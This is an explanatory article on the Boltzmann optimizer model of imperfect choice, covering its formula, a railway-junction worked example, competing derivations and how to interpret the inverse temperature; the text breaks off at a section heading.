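# Boltzmann optimizers: a model of imperfect optimization and its limit as optimization power grows

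## What is a Boltzmann optimizer?

A Boltzmann optimizer is a mathematical model of an agent that favours better options but does not reliably choose the best one. The agent starts from a probability distribution over its options, which describes what would happen if it made no effort, and shifts probability towards the options it values more. One number sets the size of the shift. At zero, the probabilities stay the same, and as the number grows without limit, the agent comes closer to choosing the best option every time. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists use this model under other names, including softmax choice, the logit model and Boltzmann rationality. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) calls it the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

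### Why model an imperfect optimizer?

Classical decision theory describes an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. The theory leaves out the work of finding that option. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope choosing which way to flee a predator. If it compared every possible path before running, the predator would eat it before it chose. Search uses up time, food, money and computation, so an agent that is short of these often does better to settle quickly for a decent option.

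The economist Herbert Simon wrote about such agents in 1955, and the study of them is called bounded rationality. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes their deliberation as a move from one probability distribution to another. The agent starts with some probability of choosing each option, and thinking changes these probabilities only as far as its capacity for processing information allows. If the agent reaches that limit before it has singled out the best option, it may still choose any of several options.

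A model of imperfect choice also matters for inferring preferences from behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates what language models value from their choices in games where private gain conflicts with the good of others. A language model that pays little into a common pot may give little weight to the other player's payoff, or it may give that payoff full weight but fail to look beyond the current round. An analyst who assumes perfect maximization has to treat every such mistake as a preference. The paper therefore estimates preferences together with several parameters for imperfect choice, including the one that sets the strength of a Boltzmann optimizer.

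Finally, a perfect optimizer can't be used to study what happens as an agent grows more capable, because it already optimizes as well as possible. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of optimization power to study AI systems whose values differ slightly from human ones. Its informal companion post, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, describes optimization as a change in the relative probability of different states of the world. The post takes optimization power to its limit because an AI system might keep increasing its power by repeatedly improving itself.

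The model describes an agent's choices, not the process that produces them. Abels and colleagues point out that faulty reasoning can produce the same pattern of choices in a system that never computes utilities or draws an option at random. The model also doesn't describe learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses Boltzmann rationality to represent an inability to optimize the true reward, and adds a separate assumption that the agent's estimate of the reward improves over time to account for learning.

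### The formula

Let X be the set of options, which can be single actions, answers to a question or whole states of the world. The model has three ingredients.

The target utility g gives each option x a number g(x), which the agent tries to make large. The base distribution p gives the probability p(x) of each option when the agent applies no optimization. The inverse temperature β is a number, zero or greater, that sets how strongly utility shifts probability. The agent multiplies the base probability of each option by exp(βg(x)), the exponential of its utility times β. The products do not usually add up to one, so the agent divides each of them by their sum:

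π_β(x) = p(x) exp(βg(x)) / Z(β), where Z(β) = Σ p(y) exp(βg(y)), summed over every option y in X.

The Boltzmann optimizer outputs the distribution π_β, and the sum Z is its partition function. When the options form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum.

Most of the formula's behaviour is easier to see in the odds between two options x and y, because Z cancels:

π_β(x) / π_β(y) = [p(x) / p(y)] × exp(β(g(x) − g(y))).

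Optimization multiplies the base odds between two options by a factor that depends only on β and the difference in their utilities. Adding the same constant to every utility therefore doesn't change the probabilities. Whatever its utility, an option with zero base probability stays at zero, and any other option keeps a positive probability at every finite β.

The meaning of p depends on the application. Abels and colleagues give all available actions equal probability at β = 0. For Ortega and Braun, the base distribution is how an agent would behave if it had no resources for deliberation. Pitis notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models on human ratings, uses the same formula with a reference model as p. In each case, p is the baseline for measuring optimization. *The ground of optimization* attributes a related idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky,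 a writer on AI risk, who identifies optimization by outcomes that rank high for an agent and would rarely arise spontaneously. In a Boltzmann optimizer, p defines what "spontaneously" means. The essay's own test is whether a system still reaches its target after someone disturbs it on the way. The formula cannot express that test because it gives only a distribution over results, not the path by which the agent reaches them.

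The exponential form comes from physics. In 1868 Ludwig Boltzmann, working on gases in thermal equilibrium, found that the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy divided by the temperature, and Josiah Willard Gibbs gave the theory its modern general form in 1902. Replacing negative energy with utility, and one over the temperature with β, in suitable units, turns this law into the choice rule for a uniform base. This is why β is called the "inverse temperature". As a physical system cools, it goes from spreading over all its states to concentrating in those with the lowest energy. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same form in 1959 without using physics, from a condition on how the odds between two options should behave when other options are added or removed.

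A last quantity measures how far optimization has moved the agent from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of π_β from p is

KL(π_β ‖ p) = Σ π_β(x) ln(π_β(x) / p(x)).

The KL divergence is the average, under the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the factor by which each option's probability has changed. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the distributions generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with logarithms to base 2; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Ortega and Braun use the KL divergence to measure deliberation and subtract 1/β from the agent's expected utility for each nat, so a higher β means a smaller deduction for the same amount of deliberation.

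### A worked example: the railway junction

Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. Two trains approach, and the agent can send each one straight on or make it turn. People most want both trains to go straight, which is worth 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A needless turn wastes time, so the state is worth 0.7 if only train 2 turns and 0.4 if only train 1 does. If both turn, they crash, which is worth 0.0. Cross and colleagues used the example to study an agent with a wrong utility. Suppose instead that the agent's target utility is exactly the human one, and that with no optimization all four states are equally likely.

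At β = 1, the exponentials of the four utilities are 2.46, 2.01, 1.49 and 1.00, which add up to 6.97. The base probability of one quarter is the same for every state, so it cancels, and the best state has probability 2.46 / 6.97, or about 35%. The same calculation at other values of β gives the following.

| β | Both straight (0.9) | Only train 2 turns (0.7) | Only train 1 turns (0.4) | Crash (0.0) | Expected utility | KL divergence from base (nats) |
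|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 35.3% | 28.9% | 21.4% | 14.4% | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% | 0.01% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 99.995% | 0.005% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.90 | 1.39 |

An agent with β = 1 has the right values but still causes a crash about one time in seven. At β = 10 it causes a crash about one time in ten thousand, but it still makes train 2 turn needlessly in more than a tenth of cases. Choosing the better state reliably takes more optimization when the gap is small, as it is between 0.9 and 0.7. The odds of the best state against the second best are 1.2 to 1 at β = 1, 7.4 to 1 at β = 10 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 50.

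As β rises, the second-best state's probability first grows from 25% to 28.9%, then falls close to zero. A state gains probability as long as its utility is above the current average. That average is 0.5 at β = 0, so a state worth 0.7 gains at first, but the average rises with β and eventually exceeds 0.7. The KL divergence levels off near 1.39 nats, or 2 bits, which is the information needed to identify one of four equally likely states.

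### The wider class of optimizers

One can model imperfect optimization without an exponential. Cross and colleagues define an optimizer as any rule that takes an optimizing power β, a target utility g and a base distribution p that leaves no part of X out, and returns a new distribution Ω_β over the options, as long as it meets four conditions:

1. With zero power nothing changes, so Ω_0 = p.
2. The expected value of g never falls as β increases.
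3. As β goes to infinity, probability concentrates where g is large: for every number M below the supremum of g, the probability that g(x) exceeds M tends to 1.
4. As β goes to infinity, the expected value of g tends to its supremum.

The supremum is the smallest number that no option's utility exceeds. It equals the maximum when a best option exists, but it can exist even when there is no best option. For example, if an endless list of options has utilities 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the supremum is 1, although no option reaches it.

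Cross and colleagues prove that concentration of probability and convergence of the expectation are equivalent when utility is bounded, meaning that it has both a floor, m, and a ceiling, s. Here s is the supremum of utility, and P is the probability that utility exceeds M.

Suppose first that probability concentrates. The expected utility is at least M × P + m × (1 − P), because utility is above M with probability P and never below m. As P tends to 1, this lower bound tends to M. This holds for every M below s, so the expected utility tends to s. The argument depends on the floor m, which limits how far the remaining probability can pull down the average.

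For the converse, the expected utility E is at most s × P + M × (1 − P), which rearranges to P ≥ (E − M) / (s − M). As E tends to s, the right-hand side tends to 1, so P does too. This step needs the ceiling. In the junction, s = 0.9 and M = 0.7, and with the expected utility at β = 10 the inequality gives the best state a probability of at least 86.6%, compared with its actual probability of 87.6%.

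If utility has no upper bound, an optimizer can raise its expected utility by betting on larger but less likely payoffs. Suppose there is an option for every non-negative utility, and for β ≥ 1 the optimizer puts probability 1/β on an option worth β² and the rest on an option worth nothing. Its expected utility is β, which grows without bound, as the condition on expectation requires, but its probability of getting anything shrinks towards zero. Only the condition on concentration excludes this optimizer. Philosophers disagree about whether it should be excluded. Cross and colleagues cite Wilkinson, who argues that a coherent system of values has to accept such gambles, and a rebuttal by Bottomley and Williamson.

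If utility has a maximum but no minimum, requiring only that probability concentrate on good options does not rule out rare disasters. Suppose the best option is worth 1, and for β of 1 or more the optimizer puts probability 1/β on an option worth −β and the rest on the best one. Its expected utility is then −1/β. This rises with β, as required (given a base distribution whose average is below −1), but it approaches 0 rather than 1, even though the optimizer almost always gets the best option when β is large. The condition on expectation is there to exclude this case. Cross and colleagues describe a more severe failure, in which probability gathers on good options while ever worse ones, at ever smaller probabilities, pull the average down indefinitely, but the rule that expected utility never falls already excludes that.

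For a bounded utility, the Boltzmann optimizer meets all four conditions. At β = 0, every exponential equals 1, so the optimizer equals the base distribution. The derivative of expected utility with respect to β is the variance of utility under π_β, which is never negative, so expected utility never decreases as β grows. With finitely many options, the distribution concentrates on the best ones because the odds of a best option over any worse one grow exponentially with β.

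The class also includes much cruder optimizers. Another example from Cross and colleagues leaves p unchanged at zero power and puts all the probability on a single option of highest utility at any power above zero. In the junction, this optimizer would send both trains straight with certainty even at β = 0.001. A theorem that covers every optimizer in the class therefore leaves open almost everything between zero power and the limit. The Boltzmann optimizer approaches the limit gradually and has definite odds at every β, so one can use it to calculate how much optimization a given result requires.

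## Why give an imperfect optimizer this form?

Many rules favour good options without always picking the best one. An agent could take the best option nine times in ten and choose at random the rest of the time, or it could choose each option with a probability proportional to its utility. Cross and colleagues accept any rule that meets their four conditions and use the Boltzmann optimizer only as an example, without deriving its exponential form. The main arguments for that form start from the effort of processing information, conditions on the odds between options, errors in judging utility, and the effort of learning what the options are worth.

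### A cost for processing information

At Ortega and Braun's price of 1/β for each nat of KL divergence, an agent that can move from the base distribution p to any other distribution q maximizes

F(q) = Σ q(x) g(x) − (1/β) KL(q ‖ p).

They show that π_β is the solution. A short proof starts by taking logarithms in the formula for π_β, which gives g(x) = (1/β) [ln Z(β) + ln(π_β(x)/p(x))]. Substituting this for g(x) in the objective makes p cancel and leaves

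F(q) = (1/β) ln Z(β) − (1/β) KL(q ‖ π_β).

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is largest when q equals π_β, so the agent does best by choosing π_β.

At the railway junction with β = 10, the Boltzmann optimizer has an expected utility of 0.873. Subtracting a penalty of 0.099 for its 0.99 nats leaves 0.775. An agent that always sends both trains straight gets the full 0.9, but its penalty is 0.139, which leaves 0.761. At this β, the extra reliability adds 0.027 to expected utility but 0.040 to the penalty.

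The exponential comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence, so justifying it requires a reason for measuring cost that way. Ortega and Braun imagine an agent that narrows down a set of possibilities. They assume that the cost of each narrowing depends only on its probability, that less probable narrowings cost more, and that narrowing in two steps costs as much as doing it in one. If the steps have probabilities a and b, the whole has probability ab, so the cost function f must satisfy f(ab) = f(a) + f(b). Under these assumptions, f must be a negative multiple of the logarithm. They illustrate this with a gas molecule in a box, where the work needed to push the molecule into a fraction of the box is proportional to minus the logarithm of that fraction. Setting a coin or turning a train around takes more energy per bit, but they argue that the cost is still logarithmic. When deliberation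 raises an option's probability from p(x) to q(x), the option becomes ln(q(x)/p(x)) nats less surprising, and the average of this quantity under q is the KL divergence.

The weak point is the assumption that the effort of optimizing depends only on probabilities, because two options can be equally likely at the start but take very different amounts of work to find or evaluate. Neither Ortega and Braun nor *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), an earlier statement of the same theory, connects this effort to the time and memory that an algorithm uses; both leave that for future work. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* reads the KL divergence more literally, as a limit on how much information can pass through a channel to the part of the agent that acts. That reading suits an agent limited by communication, but it may not suit one limited by computation.

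A simple search procedure shows how closely the KL divergence matches the actual work of searching. *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs* describes how to sample from π_β by drawing candidates from p and rejecting most of the poor ones. If the agent accepts a candidate x with probability exp(−β(g* − g(x))), where g* is the highest utility, the accepted option follows π_β exactly. At the junction with β = 10, this takes 3.5 candidates on average. The logarithm of 3.5 is 1.25, while the KL divergence is 0.99 nats. The two are related, but this search takes somewhat more work than the KL divergence alone would suggest.

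Ortega and Braun also discuss an older objection to bounded rationality. Maximizing utility minus a cost is harder than maximizing utility, so an agent too limited to solve the easier problem can hardly solve the harder one. They reply that the agent searches at random until its resources run out, rather than solving the harder problem, and that an outside observer describes the result with a probability distribution. This answers the objection but weakens the derivation, because if the agent isn't maximizing F, we can only establish that its choices follow π_β by studying its search.

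Wolpert, in *Information Theory*, extends the argument to games, where the value of a move depends on what the other players do. Each player chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with g(x) replaced by the expected utility of a move given the others' strategies. The players' formulas depend on one another, but a fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of strategies satisfies them all. As every β goes to infinity, these solutions become Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Wolpert also explains why one cannot simply subtract a penalty for computation from the utility of each move, because the penalty applies to the whole distribution that the player works out, not to the single move drawn from it.

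### The least committed guess

The same mathematics can also be read as an observer's guess about the agent's choice probabilities, with no penalty for optimizing. The observer knows the base distribution p, which describes what the agent would do without optimizing, and the agent's average utility, and wants to assume nothing more. If p is uniform, then by the maximum-entropy principle, the observer chooses the distribution q with the highest entropy, −Σ q(x) ln q(x), among those with the right average utility. For any other p, the observer chooses the one with the smallest KL divergence from p, which *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) presents as the natural generalization of entropy when there is prior information.

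The answer is again π_β. Any q with the same expected utility as π_β has the same first term in F, and π_β maximizes F, so the KL divergence of q from p cannot be smaller than π_β's. An observer who knows only that the junction agent averages 0.61 should therefore guess the Boltzmann optimizer's probabilities at β = 1. Wolpert notes that maximizing expected utility at a fixed entropy gives the same formula. In *Distributed Constrained Optimization with Semicoordinate Transformations*, Macready and Wolpert (2018) use this equivalence to turn optimization problems into games between agents that each control one variable.

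This argument makes the exponential in g the right guess only if a single average is all the observer knows about the agent's success. Wolpert shows that if the observer also knows the variance of the agent's utility, the exponent becomes quadratic, and the distribution can then peak at a middling utility instead of the highest one.

Entropy is also only one way to measure uncertainty. Hack (2023), in *Order-theoretic models for decision-making*, treats it as an imperfect stand-in for a more basic ordering called majorization. In this ordering, one distribution is at least as concentrated as another if, for every k, its k most likely options have at least as much total probability as the other's k most likely options. Some pairs cannot be ranked this way. For example, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) has more probability on its top option, but (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) has more on its top two. Entropy ranks the second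 as more uncertain, at 1.52 bits against 1.50, so using entropy to choose between such distributions adds a judgement beyond majorization.

### Conditions on the odds

Luce's derivation assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), without using costs or information. IIA requires that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, restates Luce's main result that choices satisfy IIA exactly when each option x has a positive weight v(x) and the agent chooses it with probability v(x) / Σ v(y).

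This formula looks like the Boltzmann optimizer, but the weights need not be exponential in utility. For example, an agent that chooses in proportion to positive utilities also satisfies IIA. Pitis therefore uses a stronger condition, called Policy IIA, under which the odds between x and y depend only on the difference in their utilities, through one function ψ that is the same for every pair. The condition uses differences because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so adding a constant to every utility should not change what the agent does.

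Now take three options, where x is better than y by d₁ and y is better than z by d₂. The odds of x against y, times the odds of y against z, must equal the odds of x against z. Hence

ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂),

which is a form of Cauchy's functional equation. If a gap of 1 gives odds of 3 to 1, a gap of 2 has to give 9 to 1, and a gap of one half gives √3 to 1. The same reasoning fixes ψ at every fraction, and the requirement that better options are more likely rules out erratic behaviour in between. The only solution is ψ(d) = exp(βd), with β = ln ψ(1). For a non-uniform base distribution, the corresponding condition adds the logarithm of the base odds to βd.

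Several common rules don't satisfy the condition. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws a guess about each option's value from its beliefs and takes the option with the highest guess. Pitis gives an example in which option a is worth 2 or 5 with equal probability, b is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability, and c is worth exactly 3. With only a and b available, the agent picks a in three of the four equally likely cases, so the odds of a against b are 3 to 1. Adding c changes the agent's choice from a to c in the case where a is worth 2 and b is worth 0. The agent now picks a in two cases and b in one, so the odds fall to 2 to 1.

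The proof needs at least three options because it uses the third to show that the odds multiply. With only two, any rule in which the odds rise with the difference in utility satisfies Policy IIA. This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people often compare answers in pairs. The exponential is a common assumption about those comparisons, but the axioms do not require it. An agent that also applies the same function ψ to larger menus must use the exponential for pairs, because the larger menus determine ψ.

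### The value of having a choice

Pitis's theorem covers not only choice probabilities but also the value of a menu of options to an agent that will choose from it. In standard expected utility theory, a random choice is worth the average utility of the options, weighted by their probabilities. Many reinforcement learning algorithms add an entropy bonus, which gives extra value to spreading probability over several options. Pitis justifies the bonus on the grounds that an agent that still has a choice can change its mind, unlike an agent facing a lottery.

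The theorem needs two more conditions, both about V(B), the value of a menu B. Improving an option must never lower the value of the menu. The other condition, Value IIA, requires that an option's choice probability depend only on how much value the menu would lose without it, in the same way for every menu. From these, and the conditions on odds, Pitis derives

V(B) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βg(x)), summed over the options in B,

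which equals the agent's expected utility plus its entropy divided by β. The main step builds a menu of three options from a single one by adding the other two in either order. Both orders must lead to the same total, and this restricts how an option's contribution can depend on its probability. Together with a similar equation for two options, it leaves only one possibility: an option chosen with probability π adds −(1/β) ln(1 − π) to the menu.

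Pitis supports Value IIA with a symmetry argument. Removing an option that has probability π multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/(1 − π), so two removals with the same π have the same effect on later choices. Value IIA requires them to have the same effect on value too. Pitis calls this "a strong assumption, doing much of the work". Given the other conditions, it is equivalent to assuming that a small improvement in an option raises the menu's value by the improvement times the option's probability. Many people would also reject its implication that a menu of ten equally good options is worth 2.3/β more than any one of them alone, even if all ten are copies of one another. The theorem also assumes the value of choice without explaining it.

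The formula for π_β follows from the conditions on odds alone, so doubts about Value IIA don't affect it. But these doubts matter when the agent makes a sequence of decisions, because the soft Bellman equation includes the entropy bonus in the value of future choices.

### A perfect chooser with noisy perception

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a different source of randomness. The agent always picks the option that seems best, but its impression of each option contains a random error. Let the impression of x be βg(x) + ln p(x) + e(x), with independent errors e(x) drawn from the same distribution. The agent's choices follow the Boltzmann formula exactly if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of an error below t is exp(−exp(−t)).

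Yellott gives a short proof, which he credits to Holman and Marley. A Gumbel error is minus the logarithm of a random waiting time Y with an exponential distribution. If v(x) = p(x) exp(βg(x)), the impression of x is ln(v(x)/Y(x)), so the option that seems best has the smallest Y(x)/v(x). Each Y(x)/v(x) is the waiting time for an event that happens at rate v(x). When such events are independent, the probability that a given one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which here is π_β(x). Dividing every impression by β does not change which is largest, so one can also read 1/β as the size of the errors relative to utility.

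Thurstone himself used normally distributed errors. The table below gives the chance of choosing the worse of two options under each assumption, when the options have equal base probability and the errors have the same variance.

| β × difference in utility | Gumbel errors | Normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.1% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 0.034% | 0.0005% |

An experiment would have trouble telling Gumbel errors from normal ones when differences are small, but the two diverge when differences are large. At a difference of 8, the agent errs about once in 3,000 choices with Gumbel errors and once in 190,000 with normal ones. A study of strong optimization depends on these rare mistakes. Their frequency depends on the tail of the error distribution, and ordinary choices reveal little about that tail.

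Yellott proves that the Gumbel is the only distribution that reproduces Luce's rule when the agent chooses from sets of three as well as pairs. With pairs alone, other distributions also reproduce it. The economist Daniel McFadden had published a related uniqueness proof in 1974, with an additional assumption about the distribution. These results require the errors to be independent. If the errors can be correlated, choices no longer identify their distribution.

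The choice of a Gumbel distribution for the errors itself needs a justification, and Yellott gives one with an example about drinks. If someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk is instead offered k identical cups of each, the chance of choosing coffee should presumably stay the same. Among the models he considers, only Gumbel errors guarantee this. The largest of k independent Gumbel errors has the same distribution as a single Gumbel error shifted up by ln k, so every drink gains the same amount and the choice probabilities don't change. With normal errors, the spread of the largest error shrinks as k grows, so extra cups make the person choose the best drink more often.

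There is also a statistical reason to expect Gumbel errors in some systems. The maximum of many random quantities often approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. Pitis notes that a learning algorithm that repeatedly maximizes over noisy estimates may therefore end up with approximately Gumbel errors. The argument requires conditions on independence and on the tails of the noise, and nobody has made it exact for sequences of decisions.

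### Paying to learn the payoffs

In Thurstone's model the errors simply exist. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, let the agent decide what to find out. The agent does not know the true state of the world, s, on which the payoff g(x, s) of each option depends. It has prior beliefs about s, can ask any question it likes, and pays λ for each unit by which the answers reduce the entropy of its beliefs. It then takes the option that looks best. The resulting probability of choosing x in state s is proportional to

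p(x) exp(g(x, s)/λ),

where p(x) is the probability of choosing x averaged over all states. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ.

The proof uses the fact that an efficient agent never acquires information that does not affect its choice. The agent therefore chooses each option under at most one set of final beliefs, and the total penalty for information equals λ times the KL divergence between the choice probabilities in each state and p, averaged over states. For a given p, the agent's problem in each state is the same as that of Ortega and Braun's agent. The remaining step is to find the best p.

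In this model, p describes the agent's average behaviour and depends on its beliefs and on λ. If the agent cannot tell the options apart before it investigates, p is uniform and the ordinary softmax rule follows. Otherwise, lowering λ changes p as well as β, so the agent does not follow the path of a Boltzmann optimizer with a fixed base distribution. p can also be zero for some options. Matějka and McKay describe a traveller who can take a red bus, a blue bus or a train. The train is worth 1/2 for certain, and each bus is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. If the traveller knows that exactly one bus is worth 1, they do best to investigate only which one it is, and they never take the train.

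Matějka and McKay say that their results depend crucially on the cost function. They defend it by supposing that the agent asks yes-or-no questions at a fixed cost each, since the reduction in entropy is proportional to the expected number of questions. The cost per question can change as the agent learns more, because only the marginal cost enters the formula, but it can't depend on what the question is about. The model does not fit a traveller who can look up one timetable in seconds but has to telephone for the other.

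### Near-duplicate options

The best-known objection to the formula concerns options that are nearly the same. The economist Gerard Debreu raised it in 1960 against Luce's condition. In the usual version, a traveller is indifferent between a bus and a train and takes each half the time. The company then adds a second bus, identical except for its colour. IIA keeps the odds between the first bus and the train at 1 to 1, and the traveller likes the second bus just as much, so each option now gets one third. The train's share falls from a half to a third, even though the only new option is a bus of a different colour.

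Pitis gives the same problem with a language model that chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. With a uniform base distribution, the paraphrases together get about 91% of the probability and the one distinct answer gets 9%. Raising β does not change this split, because the answers have equal utility. Xu and colleagues (2023), whom Pitis cites, found a related fault in systems trained on human feedback. A reward model that assumes IIA can rank answers wrongly when one kind of answer has many near-duplicates among the candidates.

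In Yellott's drinks example, duplicating every option the same number of times doesn't change the probability of choosing each kind of drink, but duplicating only some options distorts it. The formula therefore depends on how one divides the world into options, and the derivations from choice axioms and from noise include no rule for doing this.

One remedy is to change the base distribution. If p gives the ten paraphrases half of the probability in total, they keep half at every β. Ortega and Braun make a similar point about IIA, noting that a change in the set of options may change p and also β. This remedy works, but if p may change freely whenever an option appears or disappears, the model no longer predicts how choices respond to new options, and IIA loses its content.

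The nested logit model, which McFadden introduced in 1978, puts more structure on the remedy. The modeller sorts similar options into groups, or nests. Within nest k the agent chooses by the Boltzmann formula with inverse temperature β_k. The nest as a whole has the value

V_k = (1/β_k) ln Σ exp(β_k g(x)), summed over the options in nest k,

and the agent chooses between nests with probabilities proportional to exp(μV_k), where μ sets how strongly it responds to differences between nests. If μ equals every β_k, the result is the ordinary Boltzmann optimizer. If μ is smaller, similar options take probability mainly from one another. With ten equally good paraphrases in one nest and the distinct answer in another, the odds between the nests are 10 to the power μ/β_k. They are 10 to 1 in the ordinary case and about 3.2 to 1 when μ is half of β_k, which lowers the paraphrases' share from 91%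 to 76%. It approaches one half as β_k grows with μ fixed. Someone still has to decide which answers belong together, and Pitis describes the use of nested logit in training from human feedback as an open direction.

Rational inattention handles exact duplicates without added groups. If the traveller knows in advance that the two buses always have the same payoff, he has no reason to ask another question because of the second bus, and Matějka and McKay prove that the pair gets the same total probability as the single bus did. For options that are similar but not identical, the total depends on how correlated their payoffs are. In the example with the train worth 1/2, the buses' combined share falls from 100% to 50% as the correlation rises from −1 to 1. This works only if the agent knows in advance which options are alike, so it doesn't help an agent that meets ten paraphrases without recognizing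 them as paraphrases.

The same model also violates another property of the usual formula, that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Suppose a traveller is so confident about the state of the world that investigating is not worth the effort, and always takes a safe option. Adding an option with a very large gain in one state and an equally large loss in the other can make investigating worthwhile. Once the traveller knows the state, they may sometimes take a third option that was available all along but was too risky before. No model with Thurstone's independent errors can produce this behaviour.

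### How independent are the derivations?

Pitis lists six derivations of the formula from economics, psychology and information theory, and takes their agreement as evidence of its structural importance. That agreement would be strong evidence if the derivations were independent, but most of them share premises.

The information-cost argument, the maximum-entropy argument and rational inattention all measure information with Shannon's logarithm. The first two are different interpretations of the same optimization problem, and rational inattention reduces to that problem in each state of the world. If the logarithm is the wrong measure of an agent's limits, none of the three justifies the Boltzmann form.

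The noise argument depends on Luce's condition (IIA) in a similar way. Yellott proved that, among models with independent errors, only those with Gumbel errors satisfy the condition for sets of three or more options. This shows what kind of noise an agent would need to obey IIA, but gives little separate reason to think that agents do obey it. His argument from identical cups relies less on IIA because it starts from a weaker condition, though it keeps Thurstone's assumption of independent errors.

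That leaves two main starting points, the logarithmic cost and the conditions on odds, and these are closely related. Each assumes a simple rule for combining successive steps, either that costs add when probabilities multiply or that odds multiply when differences in utility add. Either assumption leads to the exponential through nearly the same equation. The connection is exact for agents that maximize expected utility minus a separate cost for each probability. Among such agents, IIA holds only if the cost is Shannon's entropy, by a theorem of Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) that Pitis uses.

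The agreement is therefore better evidence that the formula is mathematically natural than that any particular agent follows it. In practice, the agreement helps identify what must be true of an agent for the formula to apply, and some of these conditions are easy to test. Pitis suggests taking two options, adding and removing others, and checking whether the log odds between the two stay the same. In a simulation with two options of fixed value and the others redrawn 500 times, the log odds stayed constant under the Boltzmann rule but changed under every other rule tried from a family that replaces Shannon's entropy with a different measure of spread.

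## What does the inverse temperature measure?

Pitis notes that no set of axioms for the Boltzmann formula determines β, but Cross and colleagues treat a parameter of this kind as an agent's optimizing power. A short calculus argument supports this interpretation for a single agent with a fixed utility function. The interpretation is harder to justify when comparing different agents or when using β to measure how much an agent computes.

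### Utility and KL divergence as β rises

Differentiating the partition function Z with respect to β brings a factor g(x) into each term of the sum, and dividing by Z turns the weights into probabilities under π_β. The result is the agent's expected utility:

d ln Z / dβ = Σ π_β(x) g(x) = E_β[g].

The logarithm of the choice formula is ln π_β(x) = ln p(x) + βg(x) − ln Z(β), and its derivative is g(x) − E_β[g], the option's lead over the current average. Multiplying each probability's rate of change by the option's utility and adding up gives

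dE_β[g] / dβ = Var_β(g),

the variance of utility under the agent's current choice probabilities. Substituting the same logarithm into the definition of the KL divergence gives KL(π_β ‖ p) = βE_β[g] − ln Z(β). When we differentiate this, two terms cancel and leave

dKL(π_β ‖ p) / dβ = β Var_β(g).

*The geometry of moral decision making* (2025) proves all three identities for finite sets of options. Expected utility therefore rises strictly with β unless all the available options are equally good. The variance determines how much a further increase in β raises expected utility. At the railway junction, the variance is 0.115 when β = 0, because all four states are equally likely and their utilities differ widely. By β = 10 it has fallen to 0.006, because the agent almost always sends both trains straight, so raising β further would improve its choices only slightly.

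The KL divergence starts more slowly, because its derivative includes a factor β. For small β, expected utility rises by about β times the variance under the base distribution, while the KL divergence rises by only half of β² times that variance. The first improvements therefore take very little change in the probabilities. Dividing the second identity by the third gives the exchange rate at any later point:

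dE_β[g] / dKL(π_β ‖ p) = 1/β.

At β = 10, moving slightly further from the base distribution gains utility at a rate of 0.1 per nat, and at β = 50 the rate is 0.02. This agrees with the derivation that gives the agent a penalty of 1/β per nat, in which the agent stops where the marginal gain in utility equals the penalty.

### The unit of β

The exponent βg has to be a pure number, so β must have the unit of one over utility. If g measures minutes saved, β is a number per minute. Doubling g and halving β leaves βg, and therefore every choice probability, unchanged. If an analyst rescales the junction's utilities from 0–1 to 0–100, the controller's β changes from 10 to 0.1, but the controller causes just as many crashes as before.

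Pitis concludes that we can infer only the product of β and the scale of utility from choices, and that any claim about the right temperature is "vacuous without fixing the reward scale". In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, an engineer who tunes both the scale of the learned reward and the size of the KL penalty is searching over two numbers when only their ratio matters.

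Researchers who estimate β therefore have to fix the unit of utility by convention. Abels and colleagues express utility in multiples of a set number of game tokens, which lets them use one scale for β across different games. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) infers a language model's values from its actions, and changing β changes the size of the inferred values. The paper's main result, that a gap between the model's beliefs and actions narrows after reasoning, held at every β tried, so the paper sets β to 1.

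Comparing β makes sense between agents that share a utility function. If two controllers value the junction's states identically, the one with higher β does better on average. If one values punctuality and the other values fuel, the comparison is meaningless until someone decides how many minutes of delay are worth a litre of fuel. Rescaling every agent's utilities to run from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this problem. If we add an imaginary outcome to the junction, worth −1,000 and with zero base probability, the controller behaves as before, but its β after rescaling is about a thousand times larger.

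### Counting bits

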